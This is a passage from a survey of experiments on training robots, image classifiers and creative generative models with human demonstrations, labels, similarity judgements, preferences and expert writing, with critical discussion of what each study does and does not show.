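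These results took different amounts of human time, however. At about 10 seconds each, 200 demonstrations take little more than half an hour, plus time to reset the scene. HIL-SERL needed fewer demonstrations, but an operator then supervised an hour and a half of training for the memory card and two hours for the dashboard. Another hour of demonstrations might have narrowed the gap, although more demonstrations did not help in the flipping task, where imitation succeeded 47% of the time with 20 and 46% with 200. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger with a newer method on five real tasks, and measures how much human intervention each method needs as well as its success and speed. More experiments should measure intervention, because a method that performs better but needs twice the supervision may be a worse choice for a factory.

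The trial counts are large for robotics. Most of the gaps are far too wide to be due to chance, though the smallest, 100% against 95% on clipping a cable into place, could be. A perfect score over 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The team ran only 10 trials on the complete IKEA shelf, and HIL-SERL succeeded in all of them while imitation succeeded in one. The ranking is clear, but 10 successes in 10 trials are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%.

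### Adding practice to a large robot model

HIL-SERL trains a separate policy for each task, while *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) starts from one large model that can attempt many tasks. The model, built by the company Physical Intelligence, is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction such as "make me an espresso" and outputs motor commands. It had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on various robots before the team let it practise making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes.

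People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and on some attempts an operator stepped in to correct the robot. A second network learned to predict how much longer the robot would need to succeed. The team labelled an action "positive" if it led to more progress than the network predicted, and "negative" otherwise. They always labelled the operator's corrections positive. The policy was trained on all the labelled attempts, and the team then ran it with the label set to positive, so that it could learn from clumsy attempts without copying them.

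The main measure was throughput, the number of successes per hour. Practice more than doubled throughput for espresso and for a harder laundry task with many kinds of clothing, and roughly halved the failure rate. Most of the throughput gain must have come from faster attempts. If success rose from 80% to 90%, for example, failures would halve, but throughput would rise by only an eighth if each attempt took as long as before. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the harder laundry, and the robot once made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

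It is unclear how much of this came from the corrections. The comparison model had learned from demonstrations of each task but had none of the practice data, which for espresso consisted of 414 attempts by the robot alone and 429 with corrections. The team did not train a model on the same number of attempts without corrections, which would have separated the effect of the corrections from that of practice. On a simpler task with T-shirts and shorts, they used no corrections, and two rounds of 300 attempts each still raised throughput by 50%. People still had to judge success on that task.

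Another test is hard to interpret. The team wanted to stop the robot from folding a shirt with its collar facing down, and after two rounds of practice the robot succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, the robot learned this without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test.

Amin and colleagues caution that taking over disrupts the robot's work, that operators vary in quality, and that a correction can fix a large mistake but does little for overall speed. On the T-shirts, the policy became nearly as fast as the expert, who then found it hard to improve on anything it did. The training method also mattered. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, given the same practice data, achieved far lower throughput and struggled to improve on the starting model.

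### What another demonstration is worth

The operator's skill limits how well a policy can learn by imitation, and operators differ in skill. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared existing demonstrations from two experienced and two inexperienced operators on two simulated robot tasks. They trained policies on sets of different sizes to find how many demonstrations from each group the policies needed to reach the same success rate.

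On the first task, placing a square nut on a rod within 25 seconds, the inexperienced pair needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations as the experienced pair, or about 62 to match 40. Most of the difference arose because the inexperienced pair worked more slowly and the cloned policies copied their pace. With 100 demonstrations from each pair, the policies trained on the inexperienced pair succeeded 35% of the time within 25 seconds, against 55% for the experienced pair, but the rates were 52% and 57% within 100 seconds. On the second task, moving a can between bins, extra time reduced the ratio of demonstrations needed only from 1.88 to 1.61, so a short time limit explains only part of the difference between operators.

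Mixing operators also made the demonstrations less useful. Guo and colleagues calculated how well a half-and-half set should do if each demonstration were as useful as it was within its own group. The mixed set needed 13% more demonstrations to do that well, whatever the time limit. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, it even did worse than the set from the inexperienced pair alone, at 47% against 52%. Two people may grasp the same nut in different ways, and a policy that has learned from both may try something in between. Even among experienced operators, a policy that learned from one did better with 40 demonstrations than a policy that learned from both.

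Inexperienced operators also took 1.93 times as long to record each demonstration, so matching one good demonstration took 1.55 × 1.93, or about three times as long. If experienced operators earn $30 an hour, replacing them with inexperienced operators on the nut task saves money only if the replacements earn less than about $10 an hour, or $14 if the robot has 100 seconds. The researchers repeated the training 24 times for their main comparisons, so the estimates for these operators are fairly precise. But each group had only two people, so the results are weak evidence about experienced and inexperienced operators in general.

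For robots that must work in unfamiliar places, the variety of demonstrations may matter more than their number. *Physical AI* describes a 2025 study in which success in new settings followed a rough power law in the number of environments and objects, meaning that each doubling removed about the same fraction of the remaining error. More demonstrations in the same settings soon stopped helping. *Teach and Grow* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from large imitation experiments, in which diverse demonstrations often helped more than repeated ones under the same condition. A team with 100 hours of operator time would usually do better to divide them among many kitchens than to use them all in one.

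Data from other tasks can also reduce the need for new demonstrations. *Physical AI* cites a 2026 experiment on dexterous manipulation in which a policy with broad pretraining needed a third to a fifth as much data for a new task. Its results were mixed without further training on that task.

The largest scaling result in the survey comes from a blog post by the company Generalist AI, which trained models on more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation, or 135 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. Prediction error kept falling along a power law as the data grew, though small models stopped improving. Prediction error is an imperfect guide to success because it measures mistakes only in situations the demonstrators reached. A robot at work also reaches other situations, which is why behaviour cloning fails. Small reductions in error can still matter over a long task. Halving a 1%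 error rate per step raises the chance of an error-free 100-step run from 37% to 61%.

Most of this research concerns breadth, meaning how many places and objects a robot can handle. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats precision and reliability as largely separate from breadth, and says it is an open question how they improve with more data. A factory that needs a robot to insert a connector correctly 999 times in 1,000 therefore can't assume that demonstrations from a hundred more kitchens will help.

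## Training image recognition on human judgements of similarity and doubt

Standard image datasets give every picture a correct label, such as "cat" or "truck". The label doesn't record how easily people could mistake the picture for something else, or which other things they think it resembles. Training on this extra information has made image classifiers somewhat more accurate, mainly when they have few examples to learn from or when the test pictures differ from the training pictures. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the human judgements and how much from the other models and data used with them.

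### Hard and soft labels

A hard label gives one class a probability of 1 and all the others 0. A soft label spreads the probability over several classes. If 40 of 50 people call a blurry picture a cat and 10 call it a dog, the soft label is 0.8 cat and 0.2 dog. A classifier also outputs a probability for each class, and training reduces the cross-entropy between this prediction and the label:

```
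loss = - sum over classes c of [ label(c) × log prediction(c) ]
```

Here are the losses for three possible predictions about the blurry cat:

| Prediction | Loss with hard label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|
| cat 0.90, dog 0.09, truck 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| cat 0.90, dog 0.01, truck 0.09 | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| cat 0.80, dog 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The hard-label loss depends only on the probability given to "cat", so it is the same for the first two predictions, although mistaking a cat for a truck is a stranger error than mistaking it for a dog. With the soft label, the truck error has a much higher loss. The soft-label loss is lowest when the prediction matches the spread of human answers, whereas the hard-label loss keeps falling as the probability of "cat" rises.

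A program can also produce soft labels without asking anyone. Label smoothing moves a small, fixed share of the probability from the correct class to the others in equal parts, so for a picture of a cat, "dog" and "truck" gain the same amount. Another method, mixup, blends two training pictures and their labels in the same proportion. Human soft labels are worth paying for only if they work better than the automatic ones.

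### Half a million opinions about small pictures

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 human judgements on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. About 51 people classified each picture. The pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, and some are hard to make out. The team then trained eight neural network designs on 9,000 of the pictures at a time, using either the original hard labels or the human soft labels.

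Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 pictures. On a test set chosen to be very different, in which a zebra counted as a horse, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Every network improved on every test set. The networks trained on soft labels were also much less confident when wrong, and only slightly less confident when right.

The two arms used the same pictures but very different amounts of human work. A hard label can come from a single judgement, so the 511,400 judgements might instead have labelled hundreds of thousands of new pictures, which might well have helped more. In a second experiment, the team first trained the networks on CIFAR-10's 50,000 ordinary training pictures and then fine-tuned them on the 9,000. They report that human labels caused no loss of accuracy in this setting, but do not report a gain.

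The second experiment did compare human soft labels with automated ones, using cross-entropy as the measure. These are the results for four of the eight networks on 2,000 new pictures with ordinary labels, where lower is better:

| Network | Hard labels | Mixup | Human labels averaged by class | Human labels per picture | Human labels, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
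| DenseNet | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| PyramidNet | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| ResNet preact | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The sampled version draws a new hard label from the human answers each time the picture is used in training, so the blurry cat is labelled a dog about one time in five. This version performed best or tied for best on all four networks, though its lead over mixup was sometimes small. Part of that lead may come from the added randomness, which can reduce overfitting on its own.

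Averaging by class gives every cat picture the same soft label. The ten resulting labels did about as well on this test as the 10,000 separate ones, so much of the benefit came from general knowledge, such as the fact that people confuse cats with dogs more often than with trucks. A team could estimate that from far fewer judgements. Networks trained on the separate labels were better at predicting how people would classify new pictures, which is what they were trained to do. Peterson and colleagues did not test label smoothing, so the experiment can't show how human labels compare with the simplest automated alternative.

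The study also tested robustness to adversarial attacks, which make small changes to a picture's pixels to cause an error. Under a simple attack, average accuracy across the eight networks was 20.8% with hard labels and 24.5% with human labels, and five of the eight improved. Under a stronger attack that adjusts the picture repeatedly, human labels slowed the fall in accuracy, but it still reached 1%, compared with 0% for hard labels.

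The labels were cheap by research standards, with wages of about $3,900 for 2,571 workers at $1.50 each. About 30% of the pictures accounted for most of the disagreement, so a team could save money by collecting repeated judgements only for pictures that are hard to classify.

### Picking the odd one out

Similarity judgements concern the relations between pictures. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one that differs most, which implies that the other two are the closest pair. A network represents each image as a vector, or list of numbers, and a program can calculate how similar two vectors are. If S_ij is the similarity of images i and j, the standard model of the choice is:

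```
P(i and j are the closest pair) = exp(S_ij) / ( exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk) )
```

The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability for the pair the person left together. Suppose a network gives a lizard and a fern a similarity of 2, the lizard and a dog 1, and the fern and the dog 0. A person who picks the fern as the odd one out has paired the lizard with the dog. The network gives that pair a probability of 0.24, so the loss is 1.41, and training moves the lizard closer to the dog.

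Training on ordinary labels does not directly teach a classifier which classes are similar. The classifier must separate tabby cats from every other class, but its loss doesn't depend on whether it represents tabbies as closer to other cats or to raccoons.

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, used 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements that 12,340 people had made about pictures of 1,854 objects. They left the networks unchanged and fitted a linear transformation, which recombines the numbers in the vector a network produces for each image. A naive version was fitted only to match the human choices. A second version, gLocal, also penalised changes to which images were close neighbours.

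The table gives results for one version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. Few-shot accuracy is accuracy after training on five labelled examples per class. The anomaly score is the percentage chance that the system ranks an unusual image as more unusual than a normal one.

| Measure | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human odd-one-out choices | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
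| Few-shot accuracy | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Anomaly score | 90.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |

The two transformations agreed with people equally often, but the naive one lost 20 points of few-shot accuracy while gLocal gained two. The naive version probably did worse because it destroyed fine distinctions. It kept the same nearest neighbour for only 12% of images, compared with 76% for gLocal. Agreement with human judgements is therefore a poor substitute for testing the network on its actual task.

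The gains were largest for broad categories. When the test images came from kinds of object missing from the training examples, CLIP's few-shot accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9% on one dataset. On a dataset with 100 narrower classes, it rose only from 72.2% to 73.0%. Two other versions of CLIP did slightly worse than before on those narrow classes and on recognising textures. Networks trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, improved on the broad categories but hardly at all on the other few-shot tests, and not at all on anomaly detection. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that these networks may not have learned the concepts people use to group objects, in which case rearranging their vectors can't help.

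To check that the content of the judgements mattered, the team replaced every human choice with a different one. The resulting transformation either changed nothing or made performance much worse. This rules out that fitting to just any set of choices would help, but it does not show whether another model's choices would have worked as well as human ones.

### Ten million labels from a model

Collecting similarity judgements for large datasets is impractical. Comparing every pair among 50,000 images would take about 1.25 billion judgements, according to *Words are all you need?* (2022). Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, instead trained a model on the existing judgements and had it label many more images. The paper appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) presented it as a way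 to make vision systems more robust. The method, AligNet, has three steps:

1. Fit a linear transformation of SigLIP, a strong image model trained on captioned pictures, to the same collection of 4.7 million human judgements. SigLIP's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreement among people limits the achievable score to about 66.7%. The team fitted estimated probabilities for each answer, which preserves people's doubt about close cases.
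2. Sort about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into clusters using the transformed model. Draw 10 million sets of three, with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and have the model judge which is the odd one out.
3. Fine-tune other networks, the students, to reproduce the probabilities given by this teacher model. A penalty keeps the students close to their original state.

With only one labelled example per class, the students were more accurate than before in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On pictures of pets, one network's accuracy rose to 2.7 times its original level. All the networks also improved on tests where the pictures showed different varieties of a class from those in training, such as different breeds of dog. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

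AligNet also made the student networks' uncertainty more like people's. The team asked 473 people to make new odd-one-out choices and timed them, since people usually take longer to make difficult decisions. For images from widely different categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times was at most 0.18 before the training and about 0.5 after.

But the students learned from 10 million machine-made labels and no human ones, so they might have improved simply by copying a stronger model. To test this, the team repeated the process without the first step, so that no human judgements went into the teacher. Most of the improvement with one example per class remained. The human-aligned teacher gave better results than the unaligned one in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset, a small but statistically significant advantage (p < 0.01). That difference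 is the best estimate of what human judgements added on these tests, because the full improvement over the original networks also includes the effects of the teacher's existing knowledge and the way the team chose the images.

Human judgements had a much clearer benefit for the models' agreement with people. For images from widely different categories, a standard classifier matched people's choices 36.1% of the time before training, 56.2% after copying the unaligned teacher and 67.7% after copying the aligned one. Another network, DINOv2, fell from 57.4% to 49.4% with the unaligned teacher but rose to 68.6% with the aligned one.

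SigLIP's results are further evidence that the human judgements contributed something. It improved on the tests with unfamiliar breeds after training on labels from its own human-aligned version, when it had no stronger model to copy. Some of that gain could come from the choice of images. Sets of three images drawn at random worked much worse than sets drawn from the teacher's clusters, though sets chosen using ordinary ImageNet labels worked just as well as the clustered ones.

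Muttenthaler and colleagues also tried training two student networks directly on the 4.7 million human judgements, without the teacher. In almost every setting, the students were less accurate than the original networks on ImageNet with one example per class. They overfitted to the 1,854 pictures, despite a penalty intended to prevent it. Human judgements helped only after a strong teacher model had extended them to many more images, much as a reward model extends labellers' choices to new text. Any mistakes the teacher makes in extending the judgements also enter the students' training, and the 10 million labels provide no independent check on them.

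### Where alignment helps less

Other experiments have tested tasks besides classification. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (2024), Sundaram and colleagues tested networks fine-tuned on a different set of human judgements about image similarity. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), these networks did better at counting objects, finding other pictures of the same object and marking out the regions of an image.

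AligNet training brought no benefit in several cases. SigLIP students became slightly worse at recognising blurred or noisy photographs and objects in sketches and sculptures. Training a model to treat a lizard as more like a dog than a fern doesn't help much when the difficulty is the image quality or the drawing style. SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model, gained little or got worse on the variations of ImageNet, though it still improved on most tests with few examples.

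AligNet helped larger models more, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the benefit shrinks as models improve. Among three classifiers trained on ImageNet, it raised average accuracy with ten examples per class by 2.4 percentage points for the smallest, 6.3 for the middle one and 8.3 for the largest. Before AligNet, the larger classifiers' similarity judgements were also less like people's. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports a similar pattern using people's ratings of distorted images. Larger models, longer training and other changes that usually raise classification accuracy made the networks' judgements less human-like. Better training on correct labels therefore doesn't reliably make similarity judgements human-like, and a model can be highly accurate on ordinary tests without human-like judgements.

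The kind of similarity matters too. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared vision models on several measures of human likeness. Models that agreed with people about broad similarities tended to have features that were easier for people to interpret. The study found no significant link between interpretability and attending to the same parts of an image as people, but it compared so few models that it could have missed one.

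## Training on creative work and taste

No program can check whether a story is moving or a melody is pleasant, so human input should matter more for creative work than for tasks a program can score. People can contribute finished works for a model to train on, choose between its outputs, or give directions while a system runs. A sketching program has also learned from people's facial reactions, so feedback need not be deliberate. Training on people's works and choices has made image, music and writing models much better than the same models without it. Few experiments tried a machine-made substitute for the human input, so it is less certain that people were necessary.

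### Breeding pictures

Interactive evolution uses a person's choices as its only feedback. A program displays a set of random pictures, and a person picks the ones they like. The program then combines and slightly alters the instructions that drew those pictures to make the next set. Over many rounds, the pictures come closer to the person's taste. But people usually tire after 10 to 20 rounds, often before anything notable has appeared.

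The website Picbreeder, which Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe in *Picbreeder* (2011), reduced this problem by letting visitors publish pictures and start new branches from one another's. A small network drew each picture and could gain parts in every round, so a chain of visitors could reach more complex images than one person would have the patience for. Users published over 7,000 pictures after more than 140,000 rounds of selection.

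Several earlier systems had pooled everyone's votes. When tastes conflict, pooling tends to produce mediocre pictures that satisfy nobody, whereas branching lets each person follow their own taste. A reward model fitted to many people's preference pairs has the same weakness. Woolley and Stanley cite Picbreeder in asking whether fixing an objective in advance limits what a search can discover.

Secretan and colleagues concede that the results are not as good as expert artists' work, and that most visitors showed little interest in evolving anything. Visitors' choices also improved the pictures but not the program, so a visitor who starts from scratch still gets random pictures, however many people have used the site before.

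### Preference pairs for image models

Most image generators of the early 2020s were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and then create new ones by starting from pure noise. Ordinary DPO needs the probability of each output, and a diffusion model doesn't provide that directly. Diffusion-DPO, a method from Wallace and colleagues, uses the model's error in removing noise instead:

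```
gain(image) = error of starting model - error of trained model
loss        = -log σ( β × [ gain(chosen) - gain(rejected) ] )
```

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, and β again controls how far the model may drift. If the model improves equally on both pictures, the loss stays at 0.69. It falls only when the model improves more on the picture the person chose.

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) compares Diffusion-DPO with SFT on SDXL, a widely used open image model. Both methods used Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of users' choices between generated pictures:

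| Model | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.220 | 0.51 | 5.99 |
| SDXL with SFT | 0.222 | 0.58 | 5.92 |
| SDXL with Diffusion-DPO | 0.226 | 0.76 | 5.99 |

All three scores are automated, so they don't measure how often people would prefer the new pictures. PickScore was also trained on Pick-a-Pic choices, so it is biased toward a model trained on them. The aesthetic score did not change.

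Comparing preference training with SFT helps to separate the effect of people's choices from the effect of the pictures themselves. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) reports that SFT on the Pick-a-Pic pictures made SDXL worse but greatly improved Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model. The likely reason is that the models that made those pictures were better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 and worse than SDXL. SFT pulls a model towards the quality of its examples, whereas preference labels only rank pictures against each other. The results in the table above are more mixed, since SFT slightly raised two of SDXL's three scores.

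### Automated rewards and user choices in music

*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct comparison of automated and human signals in a creative field. It used reinforcement learning to train three versions of MusicLM, a Google model that turns a written description into music.

One version trained on two automated rewards. A network called MuLan measured how well the music matched the description, and a second network estimated sound quality. Another version trained with a reward model fitted to 300,000 preference pairs from people using MusicLM online. Each user heard two 20-second clips and could give one a trophy, with no instructions about what to listen for. A third version trained first on the automated rewards, then on the users' choices.

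Experienced listeners then compared clips for 101 descriptions, with three listeners per comparison. These win rates leave out ties:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first model |
|---|---|
| Automated rewards against MusicLM | 83% |
| User choices against MusicLM | 74% |
| Both against MusicLM | 87% |
| Both against automated rewards alone | 66% |
| Both against user choices alone | 62% |

In a direct comparison, the version with automated rewards and the version with user choices did about equally well. The user choices added something that the automated rewards lacked, but were no better on their own.

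However, the automated rewards still relied partly on human input, because the sound-quality network had learned to predict people's ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The experiment therefore partly compares narrow human ratings with general human preferences. The test also suited the automated version, because listeners were asked to consider the match with the description, the sound quality and the overall appeal, and that version had been trained for the first two.

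Users preferred the clip with the higher MuLan score only 51.6% of the time, and the clip with the higher quality score 53.3% of the time, so they seem to have cared about something else. Shortening the clips from 20 seconds to between 3 and 5 lowered the reward model's accuracy from 60% to 56%. A few seconds are enough to judge sound quality, so users were probably responding partly to how the music developed.

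An accuracy of 60% is low, but the researchers agreed with the users' choices only 60% of the time, well below the agreement on Reddit summaries. Choices this close to random can still add up to a useful signal when there are 300,000 of them. The model began to over-optimise the user reward after fewer than 2,000 training steps, while the automated rewards took around 10,000 steps to optimise. The researchers added further human input by picking the final versions partly by listening to them. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that the preference data is private, so other teams cannot rerun the comparison.

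### Two thousand pictures

Very few examples of finished work can change a model's style. In *Emu*, Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained an image model on 1.1 billion captioned pictures and then fine-tuned it on 2,000 exceptional ones. Automatic filters had cut billions of candidates to 200,000, using signals such as aesthetic scores and number of likes. Trained annotators reduced these to 20,000, and photography specialists chose the final 2,000 for qualities such as balanced composition, angled light and vibrant colour.

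On a standard set of prompts, annotators found the fine-tuned model's picture more appealing 82.9% of the time and the original model's 15.4%. On prompts based on real users' requests, the fine-tuned model won 91.2% of the time. The team also varied the number of pictures and compared each version with SDXL:

| Pictures used for fine-tuning | Wins against SDXL |
|---|---|
| None | 24.8% |
| 100 | 60.3% |
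| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 2,000 | 67.0% |

Training on the first 100 pictures produced 84% of the gain. Dai and colleagues suggest that the model could already make beautiful pictures and needed only a little more training to make them consistently.

The experiment can't show how much the specialists' choices added, because it didn't include a model fine-tuned on 2,000 pictures drawn at random from the 200,000 that passed the automatic filters. Even that model would have reflected some human taste, because the filters used likes. People also wrote new captions for the 2,000 pictures the specialists chose, which may explain why the fine-tuned model followed prompts more closely as well.

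### An author's complete works

For fiction, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and models each had to write up to 450 words in the style of an award-winning author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. They received the same brief, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

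In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had only this brief. For the other, the team bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into short passages. GPT-4o described the content of each passage, and the team then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They excluded the test passages from the training data.

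The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers compared the results without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives the share of comparisons that the AI text won:

| AI condition | Style, experts | Style, general readers | Quality, experts | Quality, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief only | 29% | 51% | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned on the author's books | 74% | 80% | 58% | 70% |

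The published odds ratios look more dramatic than the win rates because they divide the odds of picking the AI text by the odds of picking the human one. For experts judging style after fine-tuning, the ratio is 8.16. Their 74% win rate means odds of about 2.8 to 1, and 2.8 squared is about 8. The same arithmetic gives the table's first row.

Fine-tuning clearly changed readers' judgements, although experts only modestly preferred the AI text on quality, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 63%. All the judgements of fine-tuned models cover only 30 AI texts, one per author. The AI text won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, so a few lucky passages can't explain the result. But those counts pool 21 general readers with three experts per pair, so they mainly reflect the general readers' taste.

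It is less clear that the model needed each author's own books. The experiment had no comparison model trained on other authors' books, or on machine-written prose with the clichés removed. An AI detector flagged 97% of the texts from the brief-only condition and 3% of those from the fine-tuned models, which suggests that much of the benefit came from no longer writing in a chatbot's style. Authors with more published text did not get better imitations. The two conditions also differed in other ways, because the brief-only results average three models and 50 authors. The brief described a passage the author had already written, so the experiment tested prose more than invention.

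The median computing cost was $81 per author, including the cost of generating 100,000 words. This excludes the authors' work of writing their books, for which the team paid only the price of the e-books.

### An editor's changes

Professional edits supply both better wording and an implied judgment that the old wording was worse. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 AI-written passages that professional writers had edited, making about eight changes in each. They trained a small reward model on 1,000 of these before-and-after pairs.

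Averaged over five sets of writing comparisons, the reward model agreed with human judgments 74.3% of the time, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4o without extra training. Part of this accuracy came from recognising AI writing. On a set that paired human texts with AI texts, the reward model scored 99.8%, but an ordinary AI detector scored 100%. When people had written both passages, the reward model scored 67.3% and the detector 47.3%, so the reward model had also learned something about quality from the edits.

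The team also trained language models to imitate the editing. These models produced 20 revisions of each of 100 drafts. Nine experienced writers gave the original draft an average rank of 2.26, a random revision 2.09 and the revision with the highest reward 1.58, where 1 is best. About three-quarters of the improvement came from selecting among revisions and a quarter from learning to edit. Even the random revisions had passed a filter that removed any scoring below the draft. As with the books, no arm used a machine-made substitute, which here would have been another model's edits.

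### Learning a rubric from expert writing

Experts often write rubrics for medical or general questions, but good prose is hard to reduce to a list of criteria. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead derive the rubric from experts' published writing. They first found that ordinary LLM judges wrongly favored AI writing. When comparing sections of good academic papers with AI replacements, the judges preferred the AI version 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. When the judges used rubrics written by GPT-5.6, they scored the AI version higher every time.

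Their remedy is a loop:

1. Remove part of a text by a strong writer and have a model write a replacement of about the same length.
2. Have a model write a rubric for that passage, following a standing instruction, and score both versions against it.
3. Show another model the cases in which the expert scored too low, and have it revise the standing instruction to widen the expert's lead. Repeat this several times and keep the best instruction.
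4. Train the writing model by reinforcement learning to score well on the new rubrics.
5. Return to the first step with the improved writer, and stop when no rubric can find a gap.

In a pilot with 13 papers, the expert went from 4.2 points behind to 2.8 points ahead on held-out papers. The early rubrics rewarded sections that crammed in material from the whole paper, while the later ones rewarded sections that included only what belonged there.

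The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model. These scores put the human text at 10:

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of academic papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

High scores on learned rubrics are weak evidence of good writing, because the model trained on some of the same rubrics. After one round of training on academic papers, it scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, higher than the human text scored, but its score on the next round's rubrics fell from 10.4 to 7.0. A second round of training fixed this drop. The team attributes the small gain on Wikipedia partly to the judge used in training, which was too weak to detect the experts' advantage.

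In blind comparisons, people also preferred the trained model to the original, by 16 to 2 for paper sections and 19 to 1 for stories. The researchers were the judges and used sections of their own papers, so they may have recognised the original model's typical faults. There were few comparisons, so the 95% confidence intervals for the trained model's win rate are wide, from 65% to 99% for paper sections and from 75% to almost 100% for stories.

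The same model wasn't trained on ordinary rubrics for comparison, so these results don't isolate the value of the expert texts. Indirect evidence suggests that the quality of the human writing mattered. Under the learned rubrics, the best-written papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, mediocre ones by 0.95 and poor ones by 0.37. A team that used poor human writing would therefore have little gap to learn from.

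### Whose taste

Experts and general readers can disagree about which writing is better. In the fiction experiment, general readers thought the AI texts written from a brief alone were better than the human ones, but experts thought they were worse. A reward model fitted to the general readers' choices would therefore have favoured prose that the experts rejected. Conversely, the reward model trained on professional edits matched crowd choices from a public chatbot site only 51.0% of the time, which is close to guessing.

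General readers also disagree with one another. Their kappa for quality in the brief-only condition was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this to diverse tastes, though careless reading would also produce low agreement. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned texts, so a model can sometimes please both. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (*Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, 2026) interviewed expert writers who had preferred AI prose and found that the experience had eroded the writers' confidence in their own taste.

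A publisher of popular fiction and a literary magazine would reasonably train on different people's choices.

### Sameness

A win rate can't measure a loss of variety, because each comparison shows only one output per model. An image model that lights every coffee mug with the same golden glow from the left might win 80% of its comparisons, even though a hundred of its mugs would look nearly identical.

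Fine-tuning on a narrow selection can make a model's outputs less varied. The guidelines for the 2,000 pictures told annotators to avoid monochromatic images, so the resulting model was probably less likely to produce a black-and-white portrait. Dai and colleagues measured visual appeal and faithfulness to the prompt, but neither measure would show a loss of variety. The direct test is to generate many outputs for each prompt and measure how much they differ.

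Li and colleagues made related measurements on stories. Sentences averaged 17 words in the human texts, 13 in the original model's and 27 after training on the learned rubrics. After training, the stories also had fewer paragraphs than before and more semicolons than the human texts. Adding a reward, computed exactly by a program, for resembling the human text on such features brought the average sentence back to about 20 words. The rubric score stayed at 8.2, so it didn't reflect the change in form. Because these are averages, they don't show whether the trained model's stories would resemble one another.

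### Directing an agent without training it

People can also improve a system's results by directing it while it works. Li and colleagues had an AI agent build benchmarks for other research agents. The agent revised each benchmark over ten rounds, and LLM judges rejected versions with broken or invalid tasks. A valid benchmark is harder and more useful when the tested model scores lower on it.

Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the revisions, scored 98.0 on the benchmark that the agent built unaided. On a benchmark about whether authors had answered their reviewers' criticisms, it scored 83.1 on the version built with one sentence of human direction and 65.9 on the version for which a person supplied a detailed specification and chose the source material. The difference was much smaller on a benchmark about dead-end research ideas, where the corresponding scores were 90.7 and 84.4.

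The 98.0 comes from a single run in which the agent also chose its own topic, so comparing it with the other scores mixes the effect of human direction with differences in subject and luck. In a better-controlled test, the team split a run in two after five rounds on a benchmark about faulty training code, and gave one half three human instructions. A model that had played no part in building the benchmark scored 48.8 on the final version from the half with instructions and 83.8 on the final version from the other half.

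None of this is evidence about training, because the agent's weights did not change. The agent would start building the next benchmark with the same abilities and would need direction again. To test training, a team could fine-tune the agent on many such directions and check whether it builds better benchmarks on its own than it did before.

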